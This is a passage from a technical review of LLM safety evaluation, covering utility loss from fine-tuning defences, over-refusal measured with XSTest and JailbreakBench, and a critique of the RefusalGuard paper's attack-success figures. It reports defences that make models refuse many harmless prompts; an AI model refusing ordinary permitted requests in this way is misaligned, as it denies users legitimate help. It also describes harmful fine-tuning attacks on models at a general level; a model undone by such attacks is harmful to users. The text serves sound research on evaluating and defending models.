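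For IFEval, MT-Bench (open-ended conversation), Minerva-Math (mathematics) and the coding part of LiveBench, the answer was between 79% and 89% of the time. Three other tests were poor matches for MMLU-Pro. Scores on MBPP (simple programming tasks) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge) usually moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less, and scores on LAB-Bench (biology research skills) showed no correlation with them.

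This supports using MMLU-Pro as a warning sign. If the score drops sharply, the model has probably lost ability in several areas. The evidence is weaker that a steady score means nothing else has been lost, which is the reassurance evaluators usually want. The 79% to 89% figures cover only cases where MMLU-Pro fell, so they don't show how often IFEval or coding scores collapsed while MMLU-Pro held steady. The correlations across all 48 combinations, between 0.46 and 0.69 for five of the tests, suggest that this can happen fairly often.

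The combinations were also attacks, many of them severe, and a defence could do different damage, such as making the model curt or evasive, which multiple-choice questions would hardly detect. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several tests where possible. IFEval and MT-Bench scores were highly correlated (0.92), so one of them is enough. MMLU-Pro, IFEval and one test in the area of the fine-tuning task would cover most needs.

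A lower score can reflect lost knowledge or a failure to follow instructions, so evaluators need to find the cause. TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score to 18%, but 22% of the model's responses gave no answer letter. It often wrote out the text of an option instead. When a language model graded the responses by meaning, the score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that other publicly released defended models achieved. TAR had therefore damaged both the model's knowledge and its ability to follow the instructions.

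The even worse collapse mentioned earlier, in the model trained with CTRL, came from the data or the training settings, and the idea behind CTRL may be harmless. CTRL trains the model on rewritten question-and-answer data. When Hossain and colleagues trained the same model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting step, its score was just as bad. For any defence that includes its own training, a control run like this separates the loss of usefulness caused by the method from the loss caused by poorly chosen data or training settings.

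T-Vaccine caused a similar collapse in usefulness. Some of the wrong answers were refusals of ordinary exam questions. The T-Vaccine paper had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on particular tasks, where such a loss is easy to miss.

### Over-refusal

XSTest's harmless questions test whether a model refuses merely because a request contains an alarming word. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench come closer to real harm. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues warn that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether to answer them. A refusal rate slightly above zero on this set is therefore not necessarily a fault.

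Standard tests of ability miss over-refusal almost completely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied jailbreak defences for diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once. With either of two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the models refused under 1% of questions on average across tests of science, mathematics and coding. On XSTest's harmless questions, the same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

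In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, a study of defences against jailbreaks, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured how often Llama-3-8B complied with 50 harmless XSTest prompts and 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions.

| Model | XSTest compliance | Alpaca compliance | Average of six ability tests | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 98% | 98.9% | 61.2% | 6.4 |
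| CAT | 18% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 5.3 |
| Augmented refusal training | 26% | 96.8% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| LAT | 60% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 6.1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 92% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 6.1 |

CAT, which trains the model against simulated attacks on its internal representation of the prompt, made the model refuse four in five of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though its average score on the ability tests rose slightly. With augmented refusal training, compliance with ordinary instructions fell by only two points, so even a large sample of everyday requests would have shown little over-refusal.

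Fail-closed alignment, the method Coalson and Hong propose, looks much better, but its training data included 200 prompts from XSTest. The 50 XSTest prompts used to test it were new to the model but had the same style. JailbreakBench's harmless requests would have been a fairer test, just as a defence trained on AdvBench should be tested on harmful prompts from another source.

Few studies have yet measured over-refusal for defences against fine-tuning, which may behave differently from defences against jailbreaks. Djuhera and colleagues do not measure it, although SafeMERGE took the ASR below the starting level in six of the eight combinations, which makes over-refusal a serious possibility. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use XSTest, but only its harmful questions, which cannot reveal over-refusal.

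The most relevant evidence comes from *DataRx* (2026), which fine-tuned three models on GSM8K with varying amounts of safety data mixed in, much as SafeInstruct does. Lower ASRs generally came with more refusals on XSTest. The source of the safety data also mattered. A small amount from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the ASR, while adding more from BeaverTails made safety worse. The trade-off is therefore common but not fixed, and better data may give the same safety with fewer wrong refusals.

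*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its defence, SEAM, is meant to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm. On XSTest, the defended model wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model, and fewer still after further fine-tuning. Its refusal rate on the harmful questions stayed high. But the fine-tuning used 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, paired with helpful answers, so it taught the behaviour that XSTest measures. Fine-tuning on mathematics might not reduce wrong refusals.

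Defences that train on refusals can reduce unnecessary refusals by adding harmless prompts to the training data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks cut this to between 14% and 17%, but the ASR on a set of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the experiment and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another. Readers will differ on whether that trade-off is acceptable, so a paper needs to report both the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the ASR.

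Without a test of usefulness, the safety figures may have no clear meaning. *Safety Offset Learning* includes control runs that trained models to refuse, and notes that a model refusing everything would satisfy all of its safety metrics. The paper therefore treats those runs as unresolved instead of counting them as evidence for its method.

Measuring over-refusal requires a judge that detects refusals, because a harmfulness classifier will rate both a polite refusal and a helpful answer as safe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared an explicit-refusal classifier with Llama Guard 3, a harmfulness classifier, on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. Even there, the two disagreed on about a tenth of the answers, and in 92% of the disagreements the model had given a safe answer without refusing.

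An evaluator should run XSTest's harmless questions and JailbreakBench's harmless requests on all three models, not just the defended one, because starting models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In Coalson and Hong's tests, Llama-2-7B already refused 28% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and it would be unfair to blame a defence for those refusals.

Both sets are small, so a rise in refusals from 10% to 15% on XSTest's 250 harmless questions is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. Here too, pairing the results by prompt will usually reduce the standard error.

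Neither set covers the customer's subject well. Someone fine-tuning a model on medical questions could add 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous to the evaluation, such as a nurse asking what dose of a common painkiller is toxic to a child. A defence that makes the model refuse those questions is unsuitable for that customer, even if the model keeps 98% of its gain on PubMedQA.

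## Checking a published claim: RefusalGuard

In May 2026, Sadia Asif and Mohammad Mohammadi Amiri of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute published *RefusalGuard*, a method for fine-tuning a model without losing its refusals. They tested it on AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench, and concluded that the fine-tuned models have attack success rates comparable to those of the starting models and remain "competitive" on ordinary tasks. Their tables are more detailed than most, so a reader can check much of this without running any experiments.

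### Small edits that avoid the refusal directions

Earlier research suggested that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether it refuses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions, and even whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations $\sum_j\alpha_j b_j$ of directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$ with every $\alpha_j\ge 0$. Before fine-tuning, Asif and Amiri extract such directions from the starting model at several layers. They form the columns of a matrix $B_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, and the matrix $P_\ell=B_\ell B_\ell^\top$ picks out the part of any activation that lies along them.

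The fine-tuning itself uses ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small edits to its hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer. The edit to a hidden state $h$ is

$$\Delta(h)=R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

Here $R$ reads off a few coordinates of $h$, $Wh+b$ supplies new values for them, and $R^\top$ writes the difference back. RefusalGuard adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

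$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert P_\ell\,\Delta_\ell(h)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term is the error on the target answers. The second is the average squared size of each edit's component along the refusal directions. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary ReFT, and a larger $\lambda$ protects those directions more strongly.

The penalty does not guarantee that refusals will survive. It applies only to the fine-tuning data, which in a benign run contains no harmful requests, so edits that spare the refusal directions on mathematics questions might still disturb them on other prompts. An edit at one layer also passes through the fixed layers above it, where it can change the refusal directions without being penalised. Asif and Amiri measured how closely activations for harmful prompts aligned with the original refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This alignment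 fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after training with RefusalGuard, and to 0.63 without the penalty.

Because the penalty is part of the fine-tuning run, RefusalGuard can't protect public weights.

### Ten harmful examples and three comparisons

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on ten synthetic harmful examples. They describe this as a controlled stress test, not a realistic use. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA and with two defences that also work on activations.

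The first is Circuit Breaker, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It trains a model on harmful text $u$ and on text $s$ whose handling should stay the same. With $h$ for the original model's activations and $h'$ for the new one's, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h_u,h'_u)\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h_s-h'_s\rVert .$$

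The first term turns the activations for harmful text at right angles to the original ones, which should interrupt a harmful answer even after the model has started writing it. The second term keeps the activations for other text unchanged.

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert v_s\rVert-\alpha\lVert v_u\rVert-\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL},$$

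where $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations on safe and unsafe text. The third term makes the activations for different unsafe prompts resemble one another, so that the model refuses consistently. The last one keeps its output on safe prompts close to the original.

These are the ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the ten harmful examples.

| Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
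|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.50% | 69.00% | 75.00% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.00% | 21.50% | 27.00% |
| RepBend | 12.00% | 10.50% | 14.50% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 2.00% | 1.80% |

The ranking is the same for all five models on all three prompt sets. RefusalGuard's worst result is 6.7%, and RepBend's best is 9.0%. Differences this large and consistent are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

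The comparison with the other two defences is less impressive than it looks, because both were built against jailbreaks. Yousefpour and colleagues say that a model trained with RepBend relearns harmful content if it is fine-tuned on unsafe data, and a Circuit Breaker model was among the 21 that Hossain and colleagues made harmful. Asif and Amiri don't explain whether they applied these defences before training the model on the ten harmful examples or combined the two kinds of training. They also don't give the defences' settings, although Yousefpour and colleagues warn that RepBend can be sensitive to them. A comparison with SafeInstruct, SafeLoRA or simple merging would have been more informative, since those methods are meant for fine-tuning.

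A better baseline than LoRA would also be plain fine-tuning with ReFT, without the penalty. Asif and Amiri ran this version but left it out of their main safety and utility tables, so part of RefusalGuard's advantage over LoRA may come from ReFT itself.

### The only starting ASR

The main tables have no row for the starting models, so they can't show that any ASR is comparable to the starting level. The paper reports a starting ASR only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a separate experiment that follows the model through training.

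| Checkpoint | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 31% | 41% |
| RefusalGuard | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Here RefusalGuard recovers 85% of the lost safety, which is a good result. But its ASR ends 5 points above where it started, and it was still rising slowly when training stopped. Asif and Amiri don't name the prompt set. If it was DirectHarm4, with all 400 prompts, the 95% interval for the rise is about 1 to 9 points, so the rise would be real. If it was JailbreakBench, with 100 prompts, the interval is about −3 to 13 points, so the result would be undecided. In either case, RefusalGuard would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points.

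These figures also fit poorly with the main results, where the same model ends at 0.85% to 2.00%. If the conditions were the same, RefusalGuard made the model refuse more than it did before training on harmful examples, which would be surprising and a reason to test for over-refusal. If the conditions were different, we can't infer the starting level in the main tables from the 7%.

Starting ASRs from other studies can't fill the gap, but they raise the same suspicion. On DirectHarm4, Zhang and colleagues measured 11.00% for this Llama model and 9.50% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model ends at 2.50% with RefusalGuard. On HarmBench, Yousefpour and colleagues found starting ASRs of 11.56% for Gemma-2-2B and 17.19% for Qwen2.5-14B, both also in the RefusalGuard study. The defended models may refuse more than the originals, but the judge or the prompts may also have been easier.

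### Refusals with the highest harm score

In every row of the safety tables, the ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Every answer therefore counts as either a refusal or a successful attack, although Asif and Amiri define the ASR as the share of prompts that get a harmful response. They don't name the judge.

They also scored how harmful each answer was. These are the shares of answers that got the top score of 5, for the same Llama models as in the first table.

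| Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 67.0% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 34.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| RepBend | 28.0% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| RefusalGuard | 21.0% | 33.0% | 23.0% |

With RefusalGuard, 99.15% of the answers to AdvBench are refusals, yet 21% have the top harm score, so at least one answer in five must be a refusal that also has the top harm score. On DirectHarm4, this overlap is at least 31%.

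One possible explanation is that the model apologises first and then gives the instructions anyway. A refusal detector that looks mainly at the opening would count such an answer as a refusal. Another possibility is that the harm judge based its score on the request and gave plain refusals the top score. We can't tell from the average scores which is right, but they rule out many answers with intermediate scores. On AdvBench the mean is 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, so if 21% of the answers scored 5, the rest averaged 1.01.

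If the first explanation is right, the true rate of harmful answers is between 21% and 33%, and RefusalGuard no longer has a clear lead. On DirectHarm4, its top-score share is higher than RepBend's for four of the five models, and for Llama it is even slightly higher than Circuit Breaker's. If the second explanation is right, the harm scores are nearly useless, and the low ASRs may be correct.

Asif and Amiri say they report several metrics because two methods with similar ASRs can differ in how severe their harmful answers are. That is a good reason to print both figures, but it doesn't explain how a refusal can count as maximally harmful. They also report that every RefusalGuard answer showed awareness that the request was harmful, but an answer that apologises and then complies could also score well on that measure.

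### Rates that don't fit the prompt sets

An ASR from a single run should correspond to a whole number of answers. RefusalGuard's 0.85% on AdvBench's 520 prompts would be 4.42 answers, and its 1.80% on JailbreakBench's 100 prompts would be 1.8. Averaging over several runs can produce such fractions. Five runs would fit both figures (22 of 2,600 answers and 9 of 500), but not RepBend's 14.5% on JailbreakBench, which would be 72.5 of 500. Asif and Amiri mention no repeated runs, seeds or averaging.

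For Gemma-2-2B, the rates suggest that only part of each prompt set was used. RefusalGuard's ASR is 1.89% on AdvBench and 6.71% on DirectHarm4, which match 3 of 159 answers and 21 of 313. LoRA's rates, 72.33% and 70.61%, match 115 of 159 and 221 of 313. Multiplying the average harm scores by 159 and 313 also gives whole numbers, so these matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper does not mention using only part of either set.

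Using a subset makes the result less precise, since three harmful answers out of 159 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 5.4%. The choice of prompts matters more. If the researchers kept only prompts that the starting model refused, for example, that model's ASR would be 0% by construction, and a defended model could only match it or do worse. The researchers also don't say which harmful prompts they used to find the refusal directions, so these may overlap with the test prompts.

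A few mean harm scores are also too low for the reported share of top scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RefusalGuard, 24% of the AdvBench answers have the top score, so the mean should be at least 1.96 even if all the others scored 1, but the table gives 1.95. Three other entries have the same small discrepancy. The definition of the top share allows "near-maximum" scores, so it may include some 4s, which would remove the contradiction.

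### GSM8K after harmful and benign fine-tuning

The main utility results come from the models trained on ten harmful examples. For two models, Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned on GSM8K itself.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | LoRA | RefusalGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | ten harmful examples | 70.5% | 60.4% | −10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ten harmful examples | 76.0% | 67.0% | −9.0 |
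| Gemma-2-2B | ten harmful examples | 65.6% | 55.2% | −10.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 78.0% | 74.3% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 81.0% | 79.3% | −1.7 |

Asif and Amiri call the loss after harmful fine-tuning modest compared with the gain in safety. Whether or not it is modest, the loss is unexpected. A model learns no mathematics from ten harmful examples, so the LoRA model should score about what it did before training, and a method that restricts changes to the model should stay at least as close to that score. But RefusalGuard scores 9 or 10 points lower. It also has the lowest accuracy of the four methods on all three utility tasks, for every model. The ReFT edits themselves might cause the loss, and results for ReFT without the penalty would show whether they do.

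The benign runs are the better test of learning, because the model had a task to learn and the defence could interfere with it. The drop in score is much smaller here. If the scores cover all 1,319 test questions, Llama's drop of 1.7 points is about 1.1 standard errors and Gemma's drop of 3.7 points is about 2.2. Across the three prompt sets, Llama's ASR is 3.5% to 5.0%, compared with 34% to 39% after LoRA, and Gemma-2-2B's is 5% to 7%, compared with 39% to 46%. These results are probably the paper's strongest evidence for anyone who runs a fine-tuning service, though they include no comparison with the other two defences.

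Without the starting scores, readers can't calculate how much of the task gain RefusalGuard retained. Two earlier studies put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 45.94% and 73.80% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. RefusalGuard would have retained 95% of the gain if the model started at the first score, 76% if it started at the second, and only 15% if it started at 79%.

The choice of metric also affects the loss. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B with RefusalGuard scores 55.2% on accuracy, 10.4 points below LoRA, and 64.4% on exact match, 2.7 points below. Asif and Amiri describe exact match as the stricter metric, but it is always higher than accuracy in their GSM8K results. A stricter count of the same answers can't be higher, so the two figures must come from different answers or different scoring rules.

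The other two utility tasks are hard to identify. The reference given for OpenOrca is OpenRCA, a benchmark about finding the causes of software failures. The reference for ARC is ConceptARC, which is based on a set of abstract puzzles with the same initials as the better-known science questions. These may be simple citation errors, but OpenOrca normally means a collection of freely written answers, and Llama's exact-match score of 72% with RefusalGuard on such answers would still need an explanation.

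### Harmless requests

Asif and Amiri note that a defence could preserve refusals by making a model generally unresponsive, and they use the three utility tasks to rule this out. But such tasks can't rule out over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the publicly released Circuit Breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that are written to look suspicious. The Circuit Breaker version complied with 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original model, even though its average on eight ability tests was less than a point lower.

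The same could be true of RefusalGuard, particularly if its ASR really is below the starting level. Its penalty discourages edits that strengthen refusal as much as edits that weaken it, which is some reason to expect less over-refusal than with Circuit Breaker, but nobody has published a measurement of RefusalGuard's over-refusal.

### The strength of the penalty

Asif and Amiri also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six values of $\lambda$. The results for $\lambda = 0.10$ match those at the end of the RefusalGuard run described earlier, so the two experiments probably used the same conditions.

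| $\lambda$ | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.749 |

This is the best evidence that the penalty works, because only its strength changes from row to row. Raising it from zero to 0.10 lowers the ASR by 29 points and utility by 0.009. Lowering the ASR by the next 5 points reduces utility by another 0.023. At 0.50 the ASR is 7%, the same as the starting model's, so this row supports the claim of a comparable ASR better than anything in the main tables. However, the test covers only one model, and neither the prompt set nor the utility measure is named. Asif and Amiri recommend values of 0.1 to 0.2, which leave the ASR 2 to 5 points above the starting model's.

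The experiment doesn't show that RefusalGuard works because it targets the refusal directions. A stronger penalty may simply make the edits smaller, so that the model learns less of everything, including compliance. Penalising the same number of random directions would test this. If the ASR fell just as far, finding the refusal directions would be unnecessary. *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, which studies models that screen conversations, reports that the structure of the activations predicts safety after fine-tuning better than the distance they have moved. This supports the general idea behind RefusalGuard, but RefusalGuard penalises distance.

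### What would settle the claim

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples or on GSM8K, models trained with RefusalGuard refuse far more often than models trained with LoRA, and those trained on GSM8K are only slightly less accurate than their LoRA counterparts. The evidence doesn't show that the ASR returns to its level before fine-tuning, or that the answers counted as refusals are harmless. Larger harmful datasets and mixtures of harmful and ordinary data are untested.

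The current version of the paper, its second, still has these gaps. It links to no code, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Most of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect:

1. Test the five starting models on all three full prompt sets, with the same judge and settings as the defended ones. This takes 5,100 answers and no training.
2. Read the answers that count as refusals but have the top harm score. For Llama with RefusalGuard, there should be just over 100 on AdvBench and about 125 on DirectHarm4, if the full sets were used.
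3. Report the starting scores on GSM8K, and add ReFT without the penalty to every main table, with at least three seeds.
4. Measure over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests, saying whether the harmful JailbreakBench prompts were plain requests or stored jailbreaks. XSTest would be unfair as the only test, because Zou and colleagues used it to train Circuit Breaker.
5. Repeat one run with random directions in place of the refusal directions.

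The second item should come first because, if most of those answers contain usable instructions, the low ASRs are wrong and the starting models' scores from the same judge would be too.
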